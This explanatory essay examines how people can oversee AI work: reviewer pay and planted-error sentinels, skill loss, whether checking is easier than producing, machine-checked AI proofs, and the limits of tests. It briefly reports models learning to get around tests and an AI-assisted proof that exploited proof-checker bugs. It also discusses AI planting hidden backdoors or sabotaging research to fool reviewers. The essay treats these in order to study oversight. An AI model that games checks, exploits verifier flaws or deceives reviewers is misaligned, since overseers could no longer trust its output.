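Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton School, call the pay problem the human-AI contracting paradox. An employer can't see how hard a reviewer concentrates, only whether the finished work is right. If the AI is nearly always right, someone who approves everything unread gets almost the same results as someone who reads every line. The employer must therefore tie a lot of pay to the few cases where reading makes a difference.

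Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a general version of this. In their simplest example, a reviewer who makes effort e, between 0 and 1, catches a share e of the AI's errors. Suppose the effort costs the reviewer e²/2 dollars per output in time and tedium, so full attention costs 50 cents and half attention 12.5 cents. The AI is wrong with probability p, and the employer pays R for each output that is correct after review. The reviewer's expected gain is

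R·(1 − p·(1 − e)) − e²/2

Extra effort raises expected pay at the rate R·p and raises the cost of effort at the rate e. The reviewer therefore chooses

e = R·p

The employer must pay $5 per correct output to get half attention from the reviewer when the AI is wrong 10% of the time, and $50 when it is wrong 1% of the time. Nearly all of that money goes to outputs the AI got right by itself. At the 1% error rate, the employer pays an average of $49.75 per output for attention that costs the reviewer 12.5 cents.

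If pay rises in proportion to the number of correct outputs, the payment needed to sustain a given effort grows at least as fast as 1/p, where p is the AI's error rate. Spot checks don't help, because an employer who checks one output in ten must offer ten times the reward. Yin and colleagues also consider every other scheme based on accuracy, such as bonuses for a good record. Under these schemes, the minimum payment for a reviewer who doesn't mind risk grows at least as fast as the logarithm of 1/p. This growth is much slower, but the payment still rises without limit as the AI approaches perfection.

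The general result is limited because its proof requires one payment rule to work at every error rate, and an employer who knows the error rate can adjust the rule. Suppose the AI is wrong 1% of the time and the employer pays about $82 for each batch of 100 outputs that contains no errors after review. Half attention is then the reviewer's best choice, and average pay is about 50 cents per output. But the employer must find out whether all 100 outputs are right, and a reviewer who gives the attention the employer wants still misses the payment on about four batches in ten. If the AI were wrong once in 10,000 outputs, keeping pay this low would require batches of roughly 10,000.

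Payments in the model also can't be negative, so reviewers can't be fined. With a $50 fine for each missed error, a reviewer facing a 1% error rate would choose half attention for base pay of only 37.5 cents per output. Doctors and lawyers who can lose their licences face a similar penalty. Few other people would accept a fine more than a hundred times their pay per output, and many couldn't afford it.

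AI can also raise what a firm must pay for careful work by making careless work easier. Fahn, Li and Sun (2026), in *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, model a firm that can't observe its workers' effort. Suppose careful work always succeeds and costs the worker $3 of effort, while careless work succeeds 80% of the time and costs $2. A firm that pays only for success must pay at least $5 to make careful work worthwhile for the worker. If AI lowers the two costs to $2.50 and $1, the firm must pay at least $7.50, even though both kinds of work have become easier. Fahn and colleagues expect some firms to settle for low-effort jobs, even where careful work would create more value overall.

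According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, Bastani and Cachon find that a rational firm might respond to the paradox by delaying its use of AI, by relying on the AI alone and accepting occasional failures, or by choosing a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged. Catalini and colleagues cite an earlier version of the last idea, a 2020 model by Athey and others in which workers "fall asleep at the wheel" when an AI usually decides, so a firm may hold back investment in the AI's reliability. These are predictions from models and don't show how often firms make such choices.

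### Planting errors to keep reviewers alert

Yin and colleagues' remedy is the sentinel task, a test item with a known planted error. The employer secretly replaces the AI's answer with a wrong one in a share ρ of tasks and pays a bonus b each time the reviewer corrects it. Extra effort now raises expected pay at the rate ρ·b, so in the simple example the reviewer chooses

e = ρ·b

With sentinels, the reviewer's attention no longer depends on the AI's error rate. If 5% of tasks contain planted errors and each one caught earns a $10 bonus, the reviewer gives half attention and catches half of them, so the bonuses cost an average of 25 cents per output.

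| To get half attention | AI wrong 10% of the time | AI wrong 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Average pay per output, paying for correct outputs | $4.75 | $49.75 |
| Average bonus per output, using sentinels | $0.25 | $0.25 |
| Loss per missed error that justifies paying for correct outputs | $95 | $9,950 |
| Loss per missed error that justifies the sentinel bonuses | about $5 | about $50 |

The last two rows show that sentinels keep the cost of attention from rising as the AI improves, but that attention still prevents fewer errors. At an error rate of 0.1%, even before counting the cost of making the sentinels, the bonuses are worthwhile only if a missed error costs at least about $500.

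Planted errors may also help for a reason outside the model. Reviewers tend to miss errors when they are rare, and planting errors makes them more common. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time and 5% of tasks are sentinels, reviewers see errors about six times as often, so they should be less likely to miss them.

Sentinels, which are tasks with planted errors, stop working if reviewers can recognise them before making any effort, because reviewers can then ignore everything else. Yin and colleagues simulated reviewers who judged an ordinary task 20% less likely to be a sentinel than they would have if the two looked identical. The method did somewhat worse but still beat the alternatives. The model's formula determined the simulated reviewers' effort, so the test can't show whether real people would recognise the planted errors.

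Errors the AI actually made are harder to recognise than invented ones, but they may become outdated. If an old model often added up invoices wrongly and its replacement invents plausible suppliers, sentinels from the old model will reward people for checking the sums. The employer must also know the right answer to every sentinel, which is easy for an invoice but hard for a ten-year investment plan. Sentinels therefore work best where checking was already fairly easy.

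People respond to this kind of incentive, at least in a simple task. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, asked 180 people to identify objects in 30 distorted images. For each image, they could accept an AI's answer or work it out themselves. One group earned 6p per correct answer. A second earned 3p per correct answer, plus 3p if they had solved the image themselves. A third earned 3p per correct answer, plus 6p for solving an image themselves when the AI's confidence was low.

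The targeted bonus reduced overreliance on the AI and improved accuracy. The flat bonus encouraged people to pursue it at the expense of accuracy. The researchers had chosen the images so that people were likely to do better than the AI on a third of them, so the experiment supports paying for attention where the AI is weak. It did not test whether bonuses keep people alert when errors are rare.

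### How much practice keeps a skill alive?

Even well-paid reviewers need to know the work. Bainbridge warned in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that operators who lose skill through lack of practice are least prepared when the machine fails.

Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*, model how much involvement it takes to prevent this. A firm chooses the share of work, h, that involves a worker who is less skilled than the AI. The worker loses skill at rate γ on work left to the AI. They gain skill at rate φ on work they take part in, but these gains depend on the AI sometimes failing, which it does with probability π. Skill stays constant when gains and losses are equal:

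φ·π·h = γ·(1 − h)

The share of work that must involve the worker is therefore

h = γ / (φ·π + γ)

A more reliable AI gives people fewer failures to learn from, so they must take part in more of the work to maintain their skill. Bauer (2026) calls this the reliability paradox in *The Institutional Window*. If people gain and lose skill at the same rate (φ = γ), they must take part in about 91% of the work when the AI fails 10% of the time, and about 99% when it fails 1% of the time.

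Bauer puts the share at 92% for radiology and 75% for software development. Bauer chose the parameters behind these figures to fit published evidence rather than estimating them. For software, Bauer assumes that AI fails 30% of the time, based on studies going back to 2022 of security flaws in AI-written code. With a failure rate of 5%, the same formula gives a share of 95%.

The work these percentages require depends on what counts as taking part. Singh and colleagues include deep review of the AI's output, while Bauer counts only cases that a person works through rather than simply approving the AI's answer. Under the first definition, a radiology department could keep its skills by reviewing most AI reports closely, but under the second it would have to give up most of the time savings from AI.

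The high percentages also depend on the assumption that people learn only when the AI fails. This is implausible for work people do themselves, because a radiologist who reads a scan unaided gets the same practice whether or not the software would have read it correctly. If all such work teaches equally well, the required share is γ/(φ + γ), which doesn't depend on the AI's reliability. This share is 50% when people gain and lose skill at the same rate, and 10% when they gain it nine times as fast as they lose it.

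Bauer considers an intermediate case in which checking a correct output teaches half as much as diagnosing a failure. The share for radiology then falls from 92% to 67%. Bauer thinks checking teaches much less than that, and cites the mammography experiment in which wrong AI suggestions misled radiologists. But that experiment measured how accurately people judged images, not what they learned. A better AI probably makes skills harder to maintain wherever its failures teach something that ordinary practice doesn't, but nobody knows by how much.

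The model has two other limitations when applied to reviewers. It assumes that anyone at least as skilled as the AI keeps their skill without practice, so it can't show how the best experts decline. It also describes workers who take over after the AI has failed, whereas a reviewer must first notice the failure.

Firms may not want to give workers this practice anyway. In the basic version of Singh and colleagues' model, a firm keeps workers involved only so that they can take over later. As failures become rarer, the firm has less reason to involve them and does so less, even though they need more involvement to maintain their skill. Competition for staff can change this, because ambitious workers prefer jobs that teach them something. Firms then have a reason to involve their more skilled workers, unless workers care too little about learning for it to affect which jobs they choose.

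### Are people losing skills?

The best-known field evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared examinations done without AI before and after the doctors began routinely using AI in others. The rate at which the doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 procedures, so inexperience can't explain the fall.

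The study did not assign doctors or patients at random, so something other than lost skill may explain the result. For example, if doctors used AI for the patients most likely to have adenomas, the patients they examined without it would have had fewer. Bauer notes that other researchers have disputed the study's causal interpretation and that a published correction restored a variable the study had left out. The study is still a reason to take skill loss seriously, but it does not reliably measure that loss.

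Other studies concern people who were still learning. Singh and colleagues cite research in which high-school students with unrestricted access to an AI tutor solved more practice problems, then scored below other students once they lost access. In another study, programmers who relied on AI to learn an unfamiliar code library saved little time on average and were worse at reading and debugging code on their own. This result is the most relevant to review, because reading and debugging are close to what a code reviewer does. It suggests that AI can keep people from learning these skills, which would also reduce the supply of new experts.

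Mitchell and colleagues add early evidence that people show weaker connections between brain regions when they write essays with AI. This may mean only that AI makes the task easier. To show that reviewing itself makes people worse at catching errors, researchers would need to follow reviewers and a similar group who keep doing the work by hand for months, then compare how many errors each group catches.

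### Can better working conditions preserve attention and skill?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that AI developers should treat the mental demands on reviewers as seriously as the AI's abilities. Several of their proposals would make it harder to approve work without thinking. A reviewer might have to record their own answer before seeing the AI's, or state what evidence would change their mind. Software could also group related actions so that the reviewer judges a whole step at once and isn't interrupted for each command.

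Under other proposals, employers could give reviewers breaks, rotate them between tasks, and have them regularly do the work without AI. The oil company Shell already does something similar to the last of these by requiring new staff to define a problem themselves before using AI on it. Employers could also stop rewarding people for the volume they approve, and bar anyone who benefits from an approval from reviewing the work.

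Employers could also look for warning signs, such as reviewers who spend less and less time on each output but approve the same share. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting errors for this purpose too, and giving reviewers who miss one a break or more training. They acknowledge that this monitoring is workplace surveillance and that employers could use the data to judge staff performance.

One advantage of many of these measures is that they don't rely on tired reviewers to notice their own fatigue. But Mitchell and colleagues drew their proposals from earlier research and have not tested the whole package on people who supervise AI agents. The measures also take time. A reviewer who must reach their own answer first does much of the work that the AI was supposed to save, so a firm under pressure to cut costs may drop the most useful measures first.

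The amount of unaided practice people need is especially important. An employer can schedule one day in ten like any other training, but if people must do nine-tenths of the work themselves to keep their skills, most of the benefit of AI is lost.

### When would losing review do little harm?

If an AI's errors become rare and mild enough, it may not matter that reviewers are inattentive or out of practice. For example, a clinic that stops checking its AI's appointment reminders would lose an average of only half a cent per message if one in a thousand is wrong and each mistake costs $5 to fix.

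Human review can be worth its cost even when errors are rare. Suppose software that calculates radiation doses makes a serious error once in 10,000 treatments, and each error causes $5 million of harm. The expected harm is $500 per treatment, so a $100 check that catches half the errors is worth doing because it prevents $250 of harm. If the reviewers lose skill and catch only 10% of errors, the check prevents only $50 of harm. The hospital would then save money by dropping it, but patients would lose its protection.

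Losing human review does little harm only if four conditions hold. The total harm from unreviewed errors must stay small even as people use the AI more and for more important work. The errors must be easy to reverse, or at least not catastrophic. Someone must still be able to tell if the error rate rises. And when the AI is unavailable, people must be able to manage without it or wait. The average error rate is also a poor measure of risk where attackers can search for the rare inputs that make the system fail.

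Mitchell and colleagues reject the idea that better-aligned AI will make oversight obsolete, partly because they think a perfect agent is unrealistic. But many simple systems are far from perfect and still do too little harm to justify review. Mitchell and colleagues' argument is stronger for agents that can take unexpected actions with serious consequences, because it is hard to put a limit on the harm from the next error.

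Whether a better AI improves results also depends on how accurately people judge its ability. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, model workers who divide limited time among projects. If the workers know how good the AI is, a better AI improves overall results because they can safely spend less effort on each project and complete more of them. If they overestimate it, they cut their effort too much, and over some range a better AI makes overall results worse.

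### Why predictable weaknesses help

Where an AI makes errors can matter as much as how often. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, because people can then concentrate on the tasks it does poorly.

The invoice example shows why. Suppose one system gets 2% of all invoices wrong, with nothing to indicate which ones. Another makes errors only on foreign invoices, which are a tenth of the total, and gets 20% of those wrong, so its overall error rate is also 2%. As before, a check costs $5 and catches 80% of $500 errors. Checking every invoice from the first system therefore prevents an average of $8 of harm per invoice for $5. Checking only foreign invoices from the second prevents the same average harm for 50 cents per invoice, averaged over all invoices.

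Review of the second system also stays worthwhile for longer as the systems improve. If both became four times as reliable, a check on the first would prevent only $2 of harm and would no longer be worth its cost, while a check on a foreign invoice from the second would still prevent $20.

Predictable errors also reduce the incentive problem. In the earlier pay example, a reviewer would need a reward of $25 per correct output to give half attention to the first system, but $2.50 for the second. Reviewers of the second system would also see errors often enough to expect them and learn from them.

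A firm could even save money with an AI that makes more mistakes. If the second system got 30% of foreign invoices wrong, its overall error rate would be 3%, but review and missed errors together would still cost $3.50 per invoice, compared with $7 for the first system.

All this requires people to know where the AI is likely to fail, and intuition is a poor guide. *Human Learning about AI* (2024) examines the hypothesis that people rely too much on what humans find difficult when they predict how an AI will perform. A chatbot that can handle difficult questions may still miscount the letter "r" in "strawberry", a mistake few people would think to check for. An employer therefore needs records of where the AI has failed, or confidence scores that fall when it is likely to be wrong. Those records need updating, because a new version of the invoice system might handle foreign invoices perfectly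 but start making mistakes on refunds.

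## Is checking work easier than producing it, and does that last as the work gets harder?

If checking work is much easier than producing it, a few people could supervise AI systems that do far more than they could do themselves. This is the main reply to the argument that human review is temporary. Someone who can't build a phone can tell whether one works, and perhaps someone who could never have found a proof or written a program can still judge it. The mathematical results AI produced in 2026 are the best test of this reply so far, because some are far beyond what any person had managed.

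### Why some answers are quick to check

Suppose someone asks for two whole numbers, both greater than 1, whose product is 8,051. Dividing 8,051 by each prime number in order finds a factor on the 23rd try, at 83. Checking the answer, 83 × 97, takes one multiplication. With much longer numbers, the search becomes impractical while the multiplication stays easy.

Computer scientists call a problem like this an NP problem, meaning that a right answer comes with a short certificate (here, the two factors) that a computer can check quickly. P problems are those that a computer can also solve quickly. Most computer scientists believe, though nobody has proved, that some NP problems are not in P, which would mean that checking is easier than solving for those problems.

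Even a proof that checking work is easier than producing it would not settle whether people can check an AI's work, because it would cover only problems precise enough for a computer to test an answer. Nobody can write such a test for whether a company should buy its rival.

One answer to a question may have a short proof that is easy to check, while the opposite answer has none. If an input crashes a program, anyone can confirm the fault by running the program on that input. There may be no proof that short that a program has no faults, because the claim covers every possible input. Reviewers usually want to know that there are no serious faults, so they often face the harder question.

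Finally, "quickly" is a technical term meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's length. A check can meet this definition and still be too slow for a law firm. If the time to check a contract grew with the cube of its length, and ten pages took an hour, a hundred pages would take 1,000 hours.

### Leike's case that evaluation is easier

Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, argued in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* that evaluation is easier than generation in most areas of life. Football fans can tell who is winning, although few of them could play in the match. Shoppers can compare smartphones they couldn't build. Employers spend much less time judging their staff's work than the staff spend doing it, and the time spent judging would be wasted if the judgements were no better than chance.

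Leike's most specific evidence concerns NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Leike estimates that writing a paper for it takes more than 1,000 hours, while reviewing one takes 12 (four reviews of three hours each). In an experiment at the conference, separate committees agreed on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time, and on accepting the most highly rated papers 94% of the time. The 77% is less impressive than it looks, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of papers at random would agree on 62.5% of them. Agreement also doesn't show that the accepted papers are correct.

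Leike wanted AI to do most alignment research, which is research on making AI do what people want, while people evaluated the results. Leike argued that if such research were no easier to evaluate than to produce, the field would be in trouble even without AI, because a person who solved the problem couldn't convince anyone else. This is a good reason to think people can evaluate some alignment research, but a weaker reason to think they can evaluate research done by AI, because human researchers produce much less work than AI would and rarely try to deceive their colleagues.

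Leike also listed exceptions. Writing your own signature is easier than telling whether a squiggle is yours. Work designed to mislead may be much harder to evaluate than honest work. For example, a malicious AI could plant a hidden weakness in a new model just by controlling the random numbers in its training, and a reviewer who didn't know this was possible would approve the code. A reviewer also can't test a program that might be dangerous to run, so rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding a hidden flaw.

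### Wentworth's refrigerator and Christiano's pile of sand

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thinks everyday experience counts against the idea that checking work is easier than producing it. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth considers ordinary household purchases such as a keyboard, a desk and a refrigerator. Wentworth expects that research into almost any of them would reveal flaws that make life worse and would have been worth paying to avoid. Buyers don't notice these flaws, so manufacturers have little reason to fix them. On this view, people who delegate alignment research to AI will get work that is bad in ways they don't know to look for.

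The discussion under the post includes harder cases than the refrigerator. In one, a hundred workers each make a part of an expensive product that fails if any part is faulty, and the product fails on its first use. Even after the failure, the worker who made one connector can't tell whether the connector was to blame, because finding out would be a large project.

A critic in the same discussion pointed out that people can easily check whether they can sit on a chair, which is the main thing about it. Wentworth agrees that some properties are easy to check, and that people can buy or delegate work that has them. But these properties rarely include everything that matters. A chair that feels comfortable in the shop may cause a sore neck after months at a desk. In a further reply, Wentworth says that a single property that people can't easily check can block delegation if they need it to survive.

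Paul Christiano, whose views Wentworth was trying to describe, had answered a similar argument in an earlier exchange. Wentworth had observed that it is easy to write a program that eventually stops, although no general method can determine whether any given program will. Christiano compared this to asking for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Measuring a pile of 6.0000001 inches takes very precise instruments, but the customer can just ask for a taller pile. Likewise, someone who can't tell whether a program stops can ask for one that obviously does.

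This is a good answer when the reviewer knows they are unsure. Wentworth replied that an adversary would look for work that seems obviously fine and isn't. Christiano accepted that such work could fool a reviewer, but expected that someone else could point out the trick and the reviewer would then recognise it. For example, finding a security hole in a large program is very hard, but confirming one that someone has found is usually easy. Leike's *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* relies on the same difference and proposes that AI find the bugs and people confirm them.

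Confirming individual flaws still doesn't show that none remain. This problem can arise even if the AI doesn't want to deceive anyone. A comment on *A minimal viable product for alignment* objects that if developers select research that looks promising to human reviewers, they also select for research that fools those reviewers. Christiano's reply therefore depends on how good the available fault-finders are and whether anyone has a reason to use them.

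### Easier than producing it, but still too expensive

Much of this disagreement comes from comparing different things. Leike compares checking with producing and claims that checking takes less work. Wentworth's examples mostly show that checking thoroughly takes more work than people will do. Both can be right about a refrigerator, since a week of research is much less work than designing one and much more than a shopper will do.

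As in *GDPval*, the comparison changes when AI does the producing. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers that its models had written. Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that the models worked for an average of three hours on each result, or about 2,170 hours in all. At Leike's figure of 12 hours per paper, reviewing them would take people 8,664 hours, more than four years of full-time work for one person. Checking these papers would therefore take about four times as long as the AI took to write them, even though checking a paper may take only about 1% of the time a human author would need to write it.

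To keep up with output on this scale, people need a way to check each result using very little human time, and mathematics has one.

### A counterexample anyone can check

In July 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open since 1939. The AI model Claude Fable had helped to find the counterexample. The conjecture concerns maps that turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches or squeezes space near each point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another map of the same kind can undo the original.

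The counterexample is a map defined by three formulas in three variables. To check it, a reader computes the determinant, sees that every variable cancels, and then finds two different points that the map sends to the same place. The map has no inverse, because an inverse would have to send one point back to two places.

A few lines of code, which Quantum Calculus' *Jacobian conjecture solution* provides, are enough to check the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) confirmed the result with a proof-checking program in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, an entry dated the day of the announcement. Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new, that the example is extremely quick to verify and that brute force was highly unlikely to find it.

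This is the ideal case for Leike's claim, because mathematicians had failed to find the answer for decades and it took minutes to check. But most mathematical results are not single examples, and their proofs can be very long.

### How a proof checker replaces a reader

On 20 November 2026, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, which concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Anthropic's models had produced the 17-million-line proof. At SmartBear's top pace of 500 lines an hour, one person would need about 17 years of full-time work to read it. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the day after its release, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

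They could do this because the proof was in Lean, a language for writing mathematics so precisely that a computer can check every step. The part of Lean that does the checking, called the kernel, accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. A long, persuasive argument with one false step may fool a human reader, but the kernel rejects it, whoever wrote it. Readers can therefore accept the proof without trusting its author or following the argument, as long as they trust the kernel, the proof's basic assumptions, and the statement at the top that sets out what it proves.

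The communities checked four things. The statement had to express what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. Lean had to process the 17 million lines without errors. The final theorem had to match the agreed statement exactly, which two independent programs confirmed. Several different kernels had to accept the proof.

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) recorded many of these checks as they finished. All 175,187 files compiled. The main theorems used only Lean's three standard assumptions, so nobody had added the conclusion as an extra assumption. One independent kernel checked the whole proof in about 28 minutes. Sutherland used Claude Code to run the checks, but dozens of other people compiled the proof and got the same result, so nobody has to rely on one AI system's report.

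Even mechanical checks need suitable equipment. Anthropic asked the writer of the mathematics blog Xena to look at a 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that it had produced. The writer's computer ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to lend a machine with 96 processor cores. Such a machine is expensive for one person, but it costs much less than paying experts to read for years.

### Does the statement mean what people think it means?

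A proof checker can't check whether a theorem is the one its readers care about. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a simple example. Fermat's Last Theorem rules out positive whole-number solutions to aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Someone might write it in Lean for all "natural numbers", but in Lean these include zero, so the statement is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as a statement, though it would reject any attempted proof.

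A mistake that makes a statement too easy is more dangerous, because the wrong statement can then be proved. *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Karazoupis, 2026) introduces such a mistake on purpose. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Karazoupis replaced the requirement that the sum equal the target with one that used subtraction. In Lean, subtracting a natural number from a smaller one gives zero, so 6 − 20 counts as 0, and the primes 3 and 3 met the new requirement for every even number from 6 upwards. All six kernel checks correctly accepted the proof, because it proved the statement as written. But among 999,998 even numbers, 3 + 3 gave the right sum for only one.

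Experts can catch such mistakes when the statement is short and uses familiar definitions. The Riemann hypothesis was an easy case because its statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and specialists had examined it carefully. Other statements need much more reading. Stating the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, takes more than 10,000 lines beyond what Mathlib contains. When the company Axiom used AI to prove the classification of finite simple groups, about 5,600 lines of definitions determined what the theorem meant. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all of them carefully.

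People may also assume that a Lean file covers more than it does. Of the 290 OpenAI papers with Lean code, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove a conjecture from 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw that the paper came with a Lean proof could easily have thought that Lean had checked the proof of the conjecture itself.

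Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) warn in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that when AI translates a written proof into Lean, it may change the argument until Lean accepts it. They report that the Lean proof for OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, doesn't correspond to the written one. The theorem is still true if it is stated correctly in Lean, but a student who learns the method from the written proof is learning an argument that no machine has checked.

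### Can the checker be wrong?

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, another famous open problem. Lean's official kernel accepted it, although the proof was invalid. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the proof exploited a missing check in the kernel, and that developers fixed the bug within an hour of the report.

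The disproof also got past an outdated version of nanoda, an independent kernel, through an unrelated bug, though an up-to-date version would have rejected it. Separate kernels still protect against errors because a false proof has to exploit a different bug in each, but strong AI models are good at finding bugs. De Moura, who created Lean, notes that the proof happened to fit both bugs and that Kumar could not rule out that the AI had seen the report of the nanoda bug.

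By October, Lean came with a kernel that had a machine-checked proof of correctness. de Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Claude wrote the kernel and the proof under close human supervision. The software that turns the kernel into a running program could still have bugs, so the developers also made a version in another programming language. Both versions accepted the Riemann proof. Further errors are possible, but a false proof would now have to get past several programs that different people wrote in different ways.

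The record of AI-written mathematics also supports machine checking. OpenAI has retracted three of its 722 papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. Aaronson writes in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that no AI result with a Lean certificate had yet needed to be retracted, while several without one had. But the results are recent, and mistakes in their statements may take longer to surface.

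### Correct but not yet understood

Knowing that a theorem is true is easier than understanding why. In November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced in *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) that its AI system had settled a long-standing question about when quantum computers can be much faster than ordinary ones, and it included a complete proof in Lean. Scott Aaronson, one of the two people who posed the conjecture, writes in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026) that he believed the proof before understanding it because it had a Lean certificate and because human experts had already gone through it and understood it.

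In the same month, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a faster method for finding the cheapest way to connect a network, a problem that had been open for decades. According to a later post by Aaronson, they wrote that AI had generated the main ideas and that their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify. Three specialists could do this for one paper, but doing it for hundreds would be a much larger task. Aaronson expects mathematicians to need years to absorb the Riemann proof.

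In the article Proofs and Prompts, Benjamin Friedman accepts results that the proof checker Lean has verified, but he calls this basically an appeal to authority, because a person who hasn't studied a proof doesn't personally know that it is right. Verification is enough for many purposes, such as engineering work that relies on a theorem being true. But a mathematician who wants to use the theorem's ideas elsewhere needs to understand it, and no proof checker makes that quick.

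### Proving things about software

A proof checker can also show that a program never does certain things. This used to take too much work for most software. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Anthropic announced that it and its partner Theorem had used Claude to write machine-checkable proofs for 123 open-source libraries (collections of code that other programs use). In some cases Claude first had to fix bugs that made the desired property false.

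The proofs cover selected security properties. In the case of a library for RISC-V chips, they show that certain test programs built from it can't crash from using memory they shouldn't. This holds for every input up to a set size, which ordinary testing could not establish. The proof doesn't cover larger inputs, programs that do several things at once, or other programs that use the library, and it doesn't show that the library gives the right answers. The seL4 proof covers much more of what its program is supposed to do, so the two projects' costs can't be compared directly. They do show that AI can now write proofs that once needed years of work by scarce experts.

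Someone still has to decide what to prove. Suppose the invoice company wants to prove that its payment software never pays more than the invoiced amount. A program that never pays anybody meets that requirement. The company can add that the program must pay every approved invoice, but a program that splits one payment between two suppliers' accounts might still meet both requirements. Each gap is obvious once somebody notices it, but the proof checker can't detect it, because only the people who run the company know the missing requirement.

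Mathematicians examine the same few important statements for years, but a company's requirements are its own, change often, and may interest nobody outside it. A commenter on Wentworth's post argues that writing down what a program should do in a formal language takes at least as much work as writing the program. That is too pessimistic for simple properties such as the absence of memory errors, which are the same for thousands of programs, but more plausible for software that must follow a country's tax law. AI can draft these requirements too, but a person must then judge whether the draft is right.

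### What tests leave out

Most software comes with tests instead of proofs. A test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. It is quick and needs no formal language, but it covers only the inputs someone chose. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and a computer that tried a billion a second would need nearly 600 years to try them all. The Bun rewrite passed all its tests but still introduced faults.

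Tests can also reject good work. SWE-bench Verified, for a time the leading measure of how well AI fixes bugs in real programs, used tests to decide whether each fix worked. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value, partly because many of the tests OpenAI examined rejected correct solutions. A test might do this if, for example, it looked for a function name the task never mentioned. People had selected these problems for their quality, so a typical company's tests may well be worse.

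An AI trained on such tests gets no credit for a correct fix that fails them and full credit for a bad fix that passes. Some models have learned to get around the tests. The more developers or companies rely on a test to choose between AI outputs, the more those outputs will have flaws the test doesn't check for. Wentworth had the same worry about refrigerators, and here programmers can observe the problem.

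### Research that nobody can test

In an essay on automating alignment research, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks which kinds of research people can evaluate. Some kinds have a number that everyone wants to improve, such as how accurately a model predicts text. The number can be misleading, but it gives immediate feedback on whether a change helped.

Most experimental science has no such number. Biologists also have to judge whether an experiment was well designed and what its results mean. Carlsmith thinks people have still evaluated this kind of work fairly well over the years, because they can run further experiments and check the mathematics. Disputes are harder to settle in fields where people can do less of either. Economists, for instance, often can't run controlled experiments.

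People can check what Carlsmith calls conceptual research only by thinking about it and arguing over it. Examples include philosophy, forecasts of the distant future, and much political debate. Experts in these fields disagree widely and persistently, so one may judge an AI's contribution brilliant while another judges it worthless. Business strategy is similarly hard to check when its results take years to arrive.

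Carlsmith considers much of alignment research experimental. For example, researchers can train a model to have a hidden bad habit and test whether a new method finds it. Other work is conceptual, such as predicting how a future system might fail before anyone can build it. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that AI could safely take over the experimental work first, and that this research would produce better ways to evaluate the conceptual work.

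Carlsmith also explains why a person might evaluate a colleague's work well and an AI's work badly. People usually judge work partly by how it was produced. A reader may trust a physics textbook because professors wrote it and were trying to get it right. There is less evidence of this kind for an AI's work, so reviewers need to read it more closely than a colleague's work of the same quality, and much more closely if the AI might be sabotaging its research.

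The plan to start with experiments is sensible, but before releasing a powerful system, someone still has to judge whether all the experiments together show that it is safe. Carlsmith accepts that this is partly conceptual work and hopes that people can do most of it without much help from AI. No further experiment can fully check that judgement in advance, and it matters more than most of the individual results behind it.

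### Which work is cheap to check?

These cases suggest a rough order, from the cheapest work to check to the most expensive.

| Work | What makes checking cheap | What makes checking expensive |
|---|---|---|
| A counterexample or a pair of factors | Anyone can redo the calculation | Very little |
| A theorem with a machine-checked proof | The kernel checks every step | New definitions that experts must read |
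| Software with a proof | The proof covers every input within its limits | Deciding what the software should do |
| Software with tests | Tests run in minutes | Inputs and requirements that the tests miss |
| Experimental research | Others can repeat the experiment | Time, equipment and interpretation |
| Strategy and conceptual research | Experts can spot some bad arguments | No test before the decision, and lasting disagreement |

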